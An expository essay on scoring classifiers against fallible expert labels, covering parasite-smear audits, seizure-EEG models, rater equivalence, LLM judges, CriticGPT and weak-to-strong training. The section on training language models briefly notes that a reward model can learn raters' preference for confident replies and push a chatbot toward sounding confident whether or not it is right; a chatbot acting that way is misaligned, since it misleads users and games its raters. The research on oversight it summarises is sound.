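*Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas disease, is visible in blood under a microscope early in an infection. Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, trained a network to find it in photographs of blood from infected mice. They cut each photograph into quarters and labelled a quarter positive if it contained the centre of a parasite that earlier researchers had marked. On 420 test images, the best of five training runs matched 89.5% of the labels.

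Three epidemiologists from the team, who had not worked on the model, then independently examined 84 of these images without seeing the labels or predictions. These were all 44 images on which the label and the model disagreed, plus 40 randomly chosen images on which they agreed. The panel's verdict was the majority vote.

| Label | Model | Images | Audited | Labels overturned | Estimate for all images |
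|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | Parasite | 246 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| No parasite | No parasite | 130 | 20 | 5 | 32.5 |
| No parasite | Parasite | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Parasite | No parasite | 33 | 33 | 3 | 3 |

Lee and colleagues calculate that correcting the nine overturned labels among the disagreements would raise the model's accuracy from 89.5% to 91.7%. They call their published scores a "conservative floor" with respect to the disagreements. They acknowledge that if they applied the panel's standard to the whole test set, the five overturned labels among the agreed negatives would partly offset the gain.

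Weighting the audit results suggests that errors in the agreed labels would more than offset the gain from re-checking the disagreements. The panel saw a parasite in a quarter of the images it examined that both the label and the model had called negative. At that rate, about 32 of the 130 agreed negatives would contain a parasite, so the model would be right on about 352 of the 420 images, or 84%. Its sensitivity would fall from 88% to about 80%. That drop matters because Lee and colleagues see the model as most useful for ruling out infection.

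Because the sample is only 20, the 95% interval for the overturn rate is wide, from about 9% to 49%. If we treat the rate of zero among agreed positives as exact, the model's accuracy is between 76% and 89%. Even the top of this range is slightly below the original score, whereas resolving only the disagreements suggested an improvement.

A co-learning loop would also miss most of the errors here. The weighted estimate is about 41 wrong labels, and only nine of them are among the disagreements. If experts reviewed every image where the model's prediction differed from the label, they would correct about a fifth of the errors.

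Some of these may be differences in definition. The panel called an image positive if it showed any recognizable part of a parasite, while the original rule required the parasite's centre to be inside the image. A parasite cut off by the edge could therefore be positive under the panel's rule and negative under the original one. But the panel used the same broad rule for the disputed images, so it would be inconsistent to accept the six corrections that favour the model and dismiss the five that count against it. A better audit would have used one rule for both the labels and the panel, and reviewed many more of the agreed negatives.

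### When the audit labels are noisy too

These corrections treat the reviewer's answer as the truth, but a team often can't afford to have its best experts review the whole audit. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method that needs those experts for only part of the audit. A classifier scores every item, ordinary raters label a random sample, and a senior expert or panel adjudicates some of that sample, which means giving those items a final label. The method is meant for estimating quantities across a whole dataset, such as how common a category is or how it varies between groups, rather than for correcting individual labels.

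For each item, the method calculates

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(\mu - g) + \frac{R\,V}{\pi\rho}\,(A - \mu)$$

Here $A$ is the item's adjudicated label (0 or 1), $g$ is a prediction of $A$ from the classifier's score and the item's other known features, and $\mu$ is a prediction that also uses the raters' labels. $R$ is 1 if raters labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of choosing it for the audit. $V$ is 1 if the item was also adjudicated and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the probability of choosing an audited item for adjudication. Each item's $g$ and $\mu$ come from models fitted to other items.

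The second term corrects the classifier using the raters, and the third corrects the raters using the adjudicator. Dividing by the probabilities makes each reviewed item represent similar unreviewed items. A single $\tilde Y$ can be far below 0 or above 1, so only averages and other summaries are meaningful.

Say there are 1,000 similar online comments, and $g$ puts the chance that each is a personal attack at 0.30. Raters label 100 of them, and $\mu$ averages 0.40 over those 100. An adjudicator then judges 25 of the 100 and calls half of them attacks, but by chance these 25 included more that looked like attacks to the raters, with an average $\mu$ of 0.44. The estimated share of attacks is

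$$0.30 + (0.40 - 0.30) + (0.50 - 0.44) = 0.46$$

The adjudicated labels alone would give 0.50. The raters' labels show that the 25 comments were not quite typical, and the method adjusts for this. Unlike the basic Dawid–Skene model, the method allows raters to be biased and to share errors, because it uses their labels only to predict what the adjudicator would say.

Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated datasets of 50,000 items, with 10% audited and up to a quarter of those adjudicated. They estimated how strongly a category was related to another variable, and the true value was 1. Treating the majority vote of two raters as correct gave estimates that were much too low, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Using only the adjudicated labels removed the bias. Adding the raters' labels through the new method kept the estimates unbiased and reduced the typical error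 by a further 17% in the easiest setting and 10% in a more realistic one. In the hardest setting, where the classifier and raters were poor and adjudication was rare, adding the raters' labels made almost no difference.

On about 116,000 real comments from Wikipedia discussions, the typical error was 15% lower than with adjudicated labels alone. This test used a separate group of raters to estimate the truth, so the result supports the sampling method but doesn't show that the labels identify personal attacks correctly.

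The method should also work for estimating a two-category classifier's accuracy, because accuracy is an average that depends linearly on the hidden labels. A co-learning team would have to choose items for review at random with known probabilities. It could review disputed items more often, but agreed items would also need some chance of selection, or their errors would go undetected. HAMLET does not meet this condition because it sends back only the most confident disagreements.

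Chew and Williams also assume that the adjudicator always gives the intended label, and they show that any bias in the adjudicator carries over into the estimate. For seizures, the method can at best recover what the adjudicating panel would have said about every stretch. The panel also has to work blind. In the worked example, a reviewer who sees the predictions and accepts 92% of the disputed ones will probably confirm nearly all the agreed ones as well. The estimate would again be about 97%, even if the team had drawn its sample carefully.

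## Scoring a classifier against fallible raters

When a panel's opinion is the best available standard, experts' labels can show whether a classifier agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. Those labels alone can't show whether the classifier finds the hidden label as often as an expert does, which is the natural meaning of "as good as an expert." The two measures are different if the experts share errors.

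### SPaRCNet and its 20 experts

Some of the HAMLET researchers later built SPaRCNet, a convolutional network that sorts ten-second EEG segments into the usual six categories. Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, compared it with 20 experts. They used the same 50,697 segments as the earlier inter-rater study, but only 9,129 had labels from at least ten of the experts. About half of those went into the test set, which covered 761 patients who were not in the training data. The team also copied each label to neighbouring segments in which the signal's power stayed steady. This brought the test set to 35,740 segments, about seven in eight of which carry a label that the experts gave to a different segment.

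The team scored each expert against the consensus of the other 19, and scored the model against that same consensus. Using one standard for both is important because experts agree with the consensus more often than with each other. A model scored against the consensus would therefore seem to beat experts scored against each other, even if it labelled exactly like one of them.

A model can score higher than most experts on such a test even though the experts define the answers. The study's supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity*, gives an example with three raters and five cases. The raters match their own majority vote on 80%, 80% and 40% of the cases, while a model that has learned to reproduce the majority vote matches it on all five.

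An expert makes one decision per segment, so for each category the expert's performance is a single point, given by the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity (the share of cases caught). The model outputs probabilities, so its false-alarm rate and sensitivity depend on the threshold, and plotting them across thresholds gives the ROC curve. If the curve passes above an expert's point, the model can catch more cases than that expert at some threshold with no more false alarms. A second curve plots sensitivity against precision, the share of calls that were correct. The table shows how many of the 20 experts SPaRCNet outperformed, with 95% intervals for the ROC curve.

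| Category | ROC curve | Precision curve | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 45% (40–55) | 50% | 95% |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 20% (20–30) | 35% | 100% |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 50% (50–55) | 50% | 95% |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 75% (75–80) | 90% | 100% |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 55% (45–65) | 70% | 100% |
| Other | 40% (35–40) | 45% | 80% |

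The model ranked near the middle of the group by ROC curve. Jing and colleagues conclude that it identifies seizures and similar patterns better than typical experts, but it beat only nine of the 20 on seizures and four on lateralized periodic discharges. They defined "superior" as an interval entirely above 50% and "noninferior" as one entirely above 20%. The intervals for two of their verdicts, superior on generalized periodic discharges and noninferior on lateralized ones, start exactly at 50% and 20%, respectively.

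For seizures, performing as well as the middle of this group is also a modest standard. On average, an expert caught 52% of the segments that the other experts labeled as seizures by consensus, and the range was 23% to 87%. When an expert labeled a segment as a seizure, the consensus label matched only 17% of the time.

SPaRCNet did best on calibration. The team grouped segments by the share of experts who chose a category, then checked how often the model chose it. A well-calibrated rater calls "seizure" on about 30% of the segments where 30% of the experts do. A model trained on all 20 experts should do well on this measure, because their high and low thresholds average out. The team also tuned the model's decision rule on the training data to bring its agreement with the experts close to their agreement with each other. Because calibration is measured against the experts' votes, a perfectly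 calibrated model will over-call seizures if all 20 experts do.

### What a shared error does to the score

Suppose experts choose between two labels on 1,000 segments. On 100 segments, nearly all the experts make the same mistake, such as calling a harmless pattern a seizure. On the other 900, each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so the consensus is almost always right.

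| | Agreement with the consensus | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 82% | 72% |
| Expert who avoids the shared mistake | 72% | 82% |
| Model that copies the consensus | 100% | 90% |
| Model that is always right | 90% | 100% |

The score ranks the two experts in the wrong order, and the two models too. It correctly ranks the model that copies the consensus above a typical expert. That model is more accurate because it has averaged out the experts' random errors. Beating experts on this kind of test is therefore good evidence that a model has less random error than they do, but no evidence about the errors the experts share.

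Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show how uncertain a classifier's true accuracy can be when some labels are wrong. If 90% of the labels are right and a classifier matches 90% of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the classifier differs only from the wrong labels, and 80% if it repeats every wrong label and adds as many errors of its own. To narrow this range, we have to assume something about how often the classifier and the raters err on the same items. Assuming that their errors are independent is especially risky if the classifier learned from those raters.

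### Rater equivalence

A classifier's score of 74% is hard to judge without knowing how experts would do on the same test. Resnick and colleagues convert the score into a number of raters. They hold out one rater's label on each item, combine the labels of a panel of other raters, and measure how well the panel predicts the held-out label. Repeating this for panels of different sizes gives a curve of score against panel size. The classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the classifier against the same held-out labels.

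Suppose that on every segment 80% of experts would give one label and 20% the other, and that the more popular label varies from segment to segment. Two experts then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The majority of three experts is the popular label 89.6% of the time, so it matches a fourth expert with probability

$$0.896 \times 0.8 + 0.104 \times 0.2 = 73.8\%$$

A panel of five matches a randomly chosen expert 76.5% of the time, and no panel can exceed 80%. A classifier that matches one 73.8% of the time has a rater equivalence of three.

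The figure can be a fraction. A value of 2.4 means a panel with three raters on 40% of the items and two on the rest. Resnick and colleagues calculated it for three existing datasets, using a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 4.24 raters, and 7.63 after they recalibrated its probabilities. A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 raters, about as informative as having one person rate half of the stories. Reddit votes, used to predict which of two pictures people would prefer, were worth 2.39 raters, although most pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes.

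The result depends on how the panel combines its labels, and a weak method makes the classifier look better than it is. For the figures above, Resnick and colleagues set the panel's predicted probability of a given next vote to how often that vote had followed the same combination of votes on other items. When they used raw vote shares instead, the Reddit votes seemed to match a panel of 11.41 people. With raw shares, a panel of one always gives its label a probability of 100%, so each mistake carries a severe penalty.

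Rater equivalence, like the comparison with 19 experts, cannot reveal mistakes that the raters share. The panel and the held-out rater come from the same pool, so a mistake common to the pool counts as a success for both the panel and the classifier. A classifier that always made that mistake could have a high rater equivalence partly because of it.

### One rater at a time or the majority

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results, instead of scoring it once against the majority vote. If raters legitimately differ in judgment, the value of an answer depends on how many people agree with it, and a majority vote discards that information.

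For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 segments, 95% of experts say "seizure" on 40 segments, and 55% say "periodic discharges" on the other 60. Classifier A always answers "seizure", and classifier B always answers "periodic discharges".

| | Average agreement with an expert | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 65% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 35% | 60% |

Majority scoring prefers B, which misses 40 clear seizures and gains 60 segments on which the experts are almost evenly split.

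According to Resnick and colleagues, majority scoring is justified only if two conditions hold. The first, objectivity, is that each item has a correct answer, so that disagreement is error. The second, equanimity, is that a mistake does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. A missed tumour harms the patient equally in either case, so equanimity holds for the patient. It may not hold for the hospital, which may face more legal trouble over a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have seen.

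Even when both conditions hold, majority scoring isn't reliable. The right standard is then the hidden label, and Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size guarantees the score that label would give, or even the correct ranking of two classifiers. Larger panels can make the majority less accurate. If each expert is right 60% of the time on one kind of item, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time on another kind, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger panels do worse still.

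They consider it uncommon for both conditions to hold when the truth is unavailable, because a question whose answer nobody can observe is usually subjective. Intensive-care EEG seems to be an exception. Many segments either are or aren't seizures, a missed seizure harms the patient however subtle it was, and no test can settle which segments are seizures. Borderline discharges that the terminology leaves open have no objective answer, so scoring against one expert at a time makes more sense for them. Since most datasets contain both kinds of segment, a team could report both scores. A large gap between the scores would show that the result depends heavily on segments where the experts are split.

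### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether a language model can replace human raters. The test would also work for an EEG classifier. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out rater $j$. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as rater $j$.
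2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and give the rater a point if his share is at least as high as the model's. Both get a point for a tie. Dividing by the number of items gives the model's rate $\rho_j^f$ and the rater's rate $\rho_j^h$.
3. Test statistically whether

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

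4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three experts label a segment "seizure", "seizure" and "periodic discharges", and the model labels it "seizure". If we leave out the third expert, the model matches both remaining experts and the third expert matches neither, so only the model gets a point. If we leave out the first expert instead, the model and the first expert each match one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

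Suppose that over 100 segments the model gets 80 points and an expert gets 85, with 65 ties. The model trails by 0.05 points per segment, which is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2 (p < 0.01), so it wins. It would not win with an allowance of 0.1. A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than every rater it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts because their labels cost the most, but errors in those labels may also matter most.

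Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised this to nine. No model passed on the tenth, in which three experts compared chatbot conversations. On photographs of skin lesions, two of the four models that could process images passed overall. All four passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on shape features, such as asymmetry. A model can therefore pass overall despite being weak on part of the task.

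They also prove that the ideal model under this test reproduces the raters' majority vote. Such a model ties with or beats every rater on every item, including those where the majority is wrong.

The original test requires the same raters to label all the items, which is often impractical when experts have little time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement rises by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets, 18 newer models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. The result is not very informative if the raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the raters' chance-corrected agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the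 test only when this agreement is at least 0.2.

One of their datasets consists of small photographs with an independent answer key, which people matched 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people seldom misjudge such photographs, so the models could share few errors with them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect such shared errors.

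### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

Majority scoring treats a vote of three to two as being as certain as five to nothing. A team can instead keep a probability for each possible label, estimated from the votes with a method such as Dawid–Skene, and calculate the accuracy it should expect. If $q_{ik}$ is the probability that item $i$ has the hidden label $k$, and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's answer, then

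$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{i\hat y_i}$$

Suppose five experts label 100 segments as "seizure" or "no seizure". They are unanimous on 50 and split three to two on the other 50, and the classifier matches the majority every time. Assume that both labels are equally likely beforehand and that each expert is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is then almost certainly right on a unanimous segment but only 80% likely to be right on a split one. The classifier's expected accuracy is 90%, and its actual accuracy on these segments is probably between 84% and 95%.

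Scoring against the majority would give 100%, and scoring against one expert at a time would give 80%. The 80% estimates how often the classifier agrees with an expert, while the 90% estimates how often it is right. The second estimate depends on the assumed error rate, and falls to 84% if the experts are right only 70% of the time. A team that doesn't know the error rate can report the result for several plausible values. Like Dawid–Skene, the calculation gives overconfident estimates wherever experts share a mistake.

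### Evidence from outside the raters

When objectivity and equanimity both hold, Resnick and colleagues advise teams to seek the true labels for at least a sample of items. In radiology, these may come from a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, testing it on 100 randomly chosen and verified items gives an estimate of its accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, however biased the raters are.

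A more thorough test can reveal errors that ordinary assessments share. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* (Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci, 2024) reports that 30% of patients with presumed epilepsy who undergo simultaneous video and EEG monitoring turn out to have functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a different cause. This monitoring often requires a hospital stay, usually lasts less than ten days and is available mainly at specialist centres. Electrodes inside the skull record closer to the source and could show whether experts reading the scalp signal miss real seizures. But doctors implant them only in patients who have a medical reason for it, and someone still has to interpret the recording.

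Doctors also decide who gets the more thorough test. If they biopsy only suspicious cases, the results can reveal false alarms, but the cases that everyone called negative go unchecked, as with discrepant resolution.

Later outcomes are available for more patients, but only after weeks or months, and they rarely determine the correct label for a single segment. They can still help compare two sets of labels. Jing and colleagues note that seizures and similar patterns are linked to death in hospital and can be a sign that part of the brain is about to lose its blood supply. Where the classifier and the experts differ, a team could check whose labels better predict these events. If the classifier's labels do, it has probably detected something relevant that the experts missed.

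A classifier that predicts patients' outcomes better than the experts' labels do is not necessarily better at recognizing seizures. It may have learned a sign of severe illness that predicts a bad outcome whether or not the patient has seizures. Treatment can also make the experts' labels look less informative than they were, because doctors treat the seizures that experts identify, and those patients do better if the treatment works. Some outcomes are also uncertain. Kerr and colleagues point out that patients can forget seizures that impair their awareness, and that people who trust a treatment may report fewer seizures than they had.

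The third kind of evidence is performance on the task that the labels are for. When someone can measure the result of that task, it shows whether the labels are good enough for that purpose. The task may not need very accurate labels. Kerr and colleagues cite simulations in which doctors' long-term choices of epilepsy medication changed little when seizure counts were incomplete, provided that at least 10% of seizures were counted. Labels good enough for that purpose could still be far too poor for intensive care.

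In a small test of this kind, one expert used SPaRCNet to review 15 recordings of about 12 hours each, accepting or replacing the model's label for each of 50 clusters of similar segments. This took an average of 2.1 minutes per recording. The team reported the time but not whether the accepted labels were right, and anchoring could make such a review both faster and less accurate. A trial that randomly assigned patients to monitoring with or without the model and compared their outcomes would test its usefulness without requiring the correct label for any segment.

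## Raters and models in the training of language models

Companies that train chatbots also depend on fallible raters, because there is usually no answer key for which of two replies is more helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

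$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reply that leads by 2 points therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. They also use language models to grade replies according to written instructions, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

This becomes a form of co-learning when people use model output to help them grade. Systematic errors can do more damage here than in seizure detection, where the classifier repeats its experts' mistakes but doesn't generate new EEGs that exploit them. If raters prefer confident replies whether or not they are right, the reward model learns that preference, and training then pushes the chatbot towards sounding confident.

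### Calibrating an automated judge

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the four-step method they used to build judges for chatbots' answers about the news. They all work at Forum AI, which develops these judges.

1. The team interviews senior experts about real chatbot answers and turns their reasoning into written standards. For example, one standard sorts cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial.
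2. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers, without seeing each other's labels.
3. A senior expert adjudicates the disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team revises its definition or rating scale.
4. The team freezes the standards and adjusts the judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving. It then tests the judge on answers held back from this process.

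The team measures agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for at least 0.67. The table shows the results on the held-out answers, with F1 averaged over the categories in proportion to their size.

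| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against adjudicated labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Politically neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The judge's F1 scores are not directly comparable with the experts' alpha because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. About 100 of the 159 answers tested for neutrality seem to have failed, since that many went on to the test of political lean. At that failure rate, the experts' alpha of 0.72 means that the two agreed on about 87% of the answers. The alternative annotator test would show more directly whether the judge could replace an expert, but it needs at least three raters.

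Freezing the standards prevents the judge from shifting the experts' labels towards its own, which is the main danger in co-learning, but it also means the judge can't correct the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets, and that adjudication hides ambiguity.

For comparison with the calibrated judge, AI coding agents built two other judges from a short task description, without the written standards or any expert labels. On detecting bad sources, the calibrated judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, and the other two had 0.03 and 0.30. This mostly shows that a model can't guess an expert panel's definition of a bad source. Because the other two judges had neither the standards nor the labels, the comparison doesn't separate the value of the standards from the value of adjusting the judge to expert labels. Even the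 calibrated judge's scores for whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

Automated judges are also susceptible to anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that seven of eight models graded the same texts lower when the prompt presented them as revisions with a low earlier score.

An earlier method used disagreements between the model and human experts to improve the labeling rules. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts write a rule about what users may post and label a few examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples using the written rule, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the wording and repeat the process. OpenAI reported that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. The Decoder's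 *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators, but well-trained moderators did better in every area tested.

Using a model is an easy way to find unclear wording, but a rule rewritten until GPT-4 applies it correctly may still confuse people. Goldfarb and colleagues instead revise their standards when experts disagree with each other. OpenAI's experts saw GPT-4's reasons before deciding what the rule should mean, whereas He and colleagues hid the models' labels from the experts during codebook revision.

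### Critiques written by a model

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Raters often can't tell whether a criticism of complex code is valid, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

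On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People with CriticGPT's help wrote more thorough critiques than people working without it. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check, second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

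These two figures come from different sets of answers, so the critique didn't necessarily help the reviewers find more problems. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down. Then the 6% of all answers that the second rater would have marked down would make up 24% of the flagged ones, even if reading the critique made no difference. CriticGPT would still have been useful for choosing which answers to review. To measure the effect of the critique, the team could have had other contractors review the same flagged answers without it.

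McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make a chatbot trained on the labels worse if they are consistent. People found more bugs with the critics' help, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings to test whether it would write better code.

### Dividing the work between people and models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining people and AI at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and labels from high-quality human raters served as the answer key. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common verdict became its answer, and the share of verdicts that matched that answer became its confidence.

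The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high because the team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

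These figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, and about 110 on the 280 that went to people. More than half of its mistakes therefore never reached a person, and people would have to rate some of the sentences where the AI was more confident to find any of them.

The team then gave workers different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Showing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and made no clear difference where it was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than those without help where it was wrong. Overall, this addition brought no significant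 gain over working without help.

The combined system reached 91.3% with evidence-only help and a majority vote. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, since the workers in this later test could have taken part in the earlier ones. In an even later round without assistance, individual workers were right 82.7% of the time and the combined system reached 90.3%.

In that last round, the evidence no longer helped. The fullest display, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered workers' odds of a correct answer by about 27% compared with no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve. A co-learning display that helps a beginning rater could make an experienced one less accurate, although the raters in this study were online workers with some practice, not professional fact-checkers.

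### Training a strong model on weak labels

Assistance may not be enough once models can do things that raters can't check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using small models in place of human raters. They trained a weak model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new items, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

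$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a range of language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what reward models do.

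Averaging out random errors can explain some of this gain, as with the seizure classifier. But a pretrained language model has also learned a great deal from other text. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student mainly learns from the weak labels which task to do, and can then do it using abilities it already has.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they often agreed with the supervisors more than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to imitate the supervisor. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

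Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, including when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student's judgment is better than the labels. In the earlier example where experts mislabelled 60 of 100 periodic discharges as seizures, a classifier with no other source of knowledge would only become more confident that all 100 were seizures.

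Later theory supports this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that training the student too much on its labels leads the student to overfit them. For models that predict quantities rather than categories, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, which would make disagreement a direct measure of improvement. But the result depends on those assumptions, since in the discharge example the classifier was wrong every time it disagreed with the experts.

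Human raters may be harder to learn from than weak models. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be good at representing human behaviour, so they may predict a rater's answers, mistakes included, more easily than the strong models in the study could imitate a small one.

### Labels from a model's own coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the rater's labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. It gives a labelled set $D$ the score

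$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled items}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for item $x_i$ after seeing the other items and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's $\alpha$, sets the balance between the two terms.

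ICM typically starts with eight randomly labelled items. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape from a bad start. ICM can also revisit labels it has already assigned.

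The correct labels for the four claims 17 + 25 = 42, 17 + 25 = 32, 8 × 7 = 56 and 8 × 7 = 54 are true, false, true, false. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the logarithms of the probabilities sum to −0.4. The labels true, false, false, true also contain no contradiction, but they follow no obvious rule. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.3, the sum is −4.8, so ICM ranks the correct labels higher.

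The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on each set of labels. The last task used human preferences instead of an answer key.

| Task | Answer key | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
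| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

Five people also tried the blog task. Wen and colleagues describe the five raters' labels as perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right, so the model seems to have been better at the task than the raters.

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this version matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which is also fallible.

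ICM can't discover an arbitrary preference. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's criteria for a good poem don't involve the sun. Likewise, ICM can't learn a hospital's own convention for borderline discharges unless someone supplies it.

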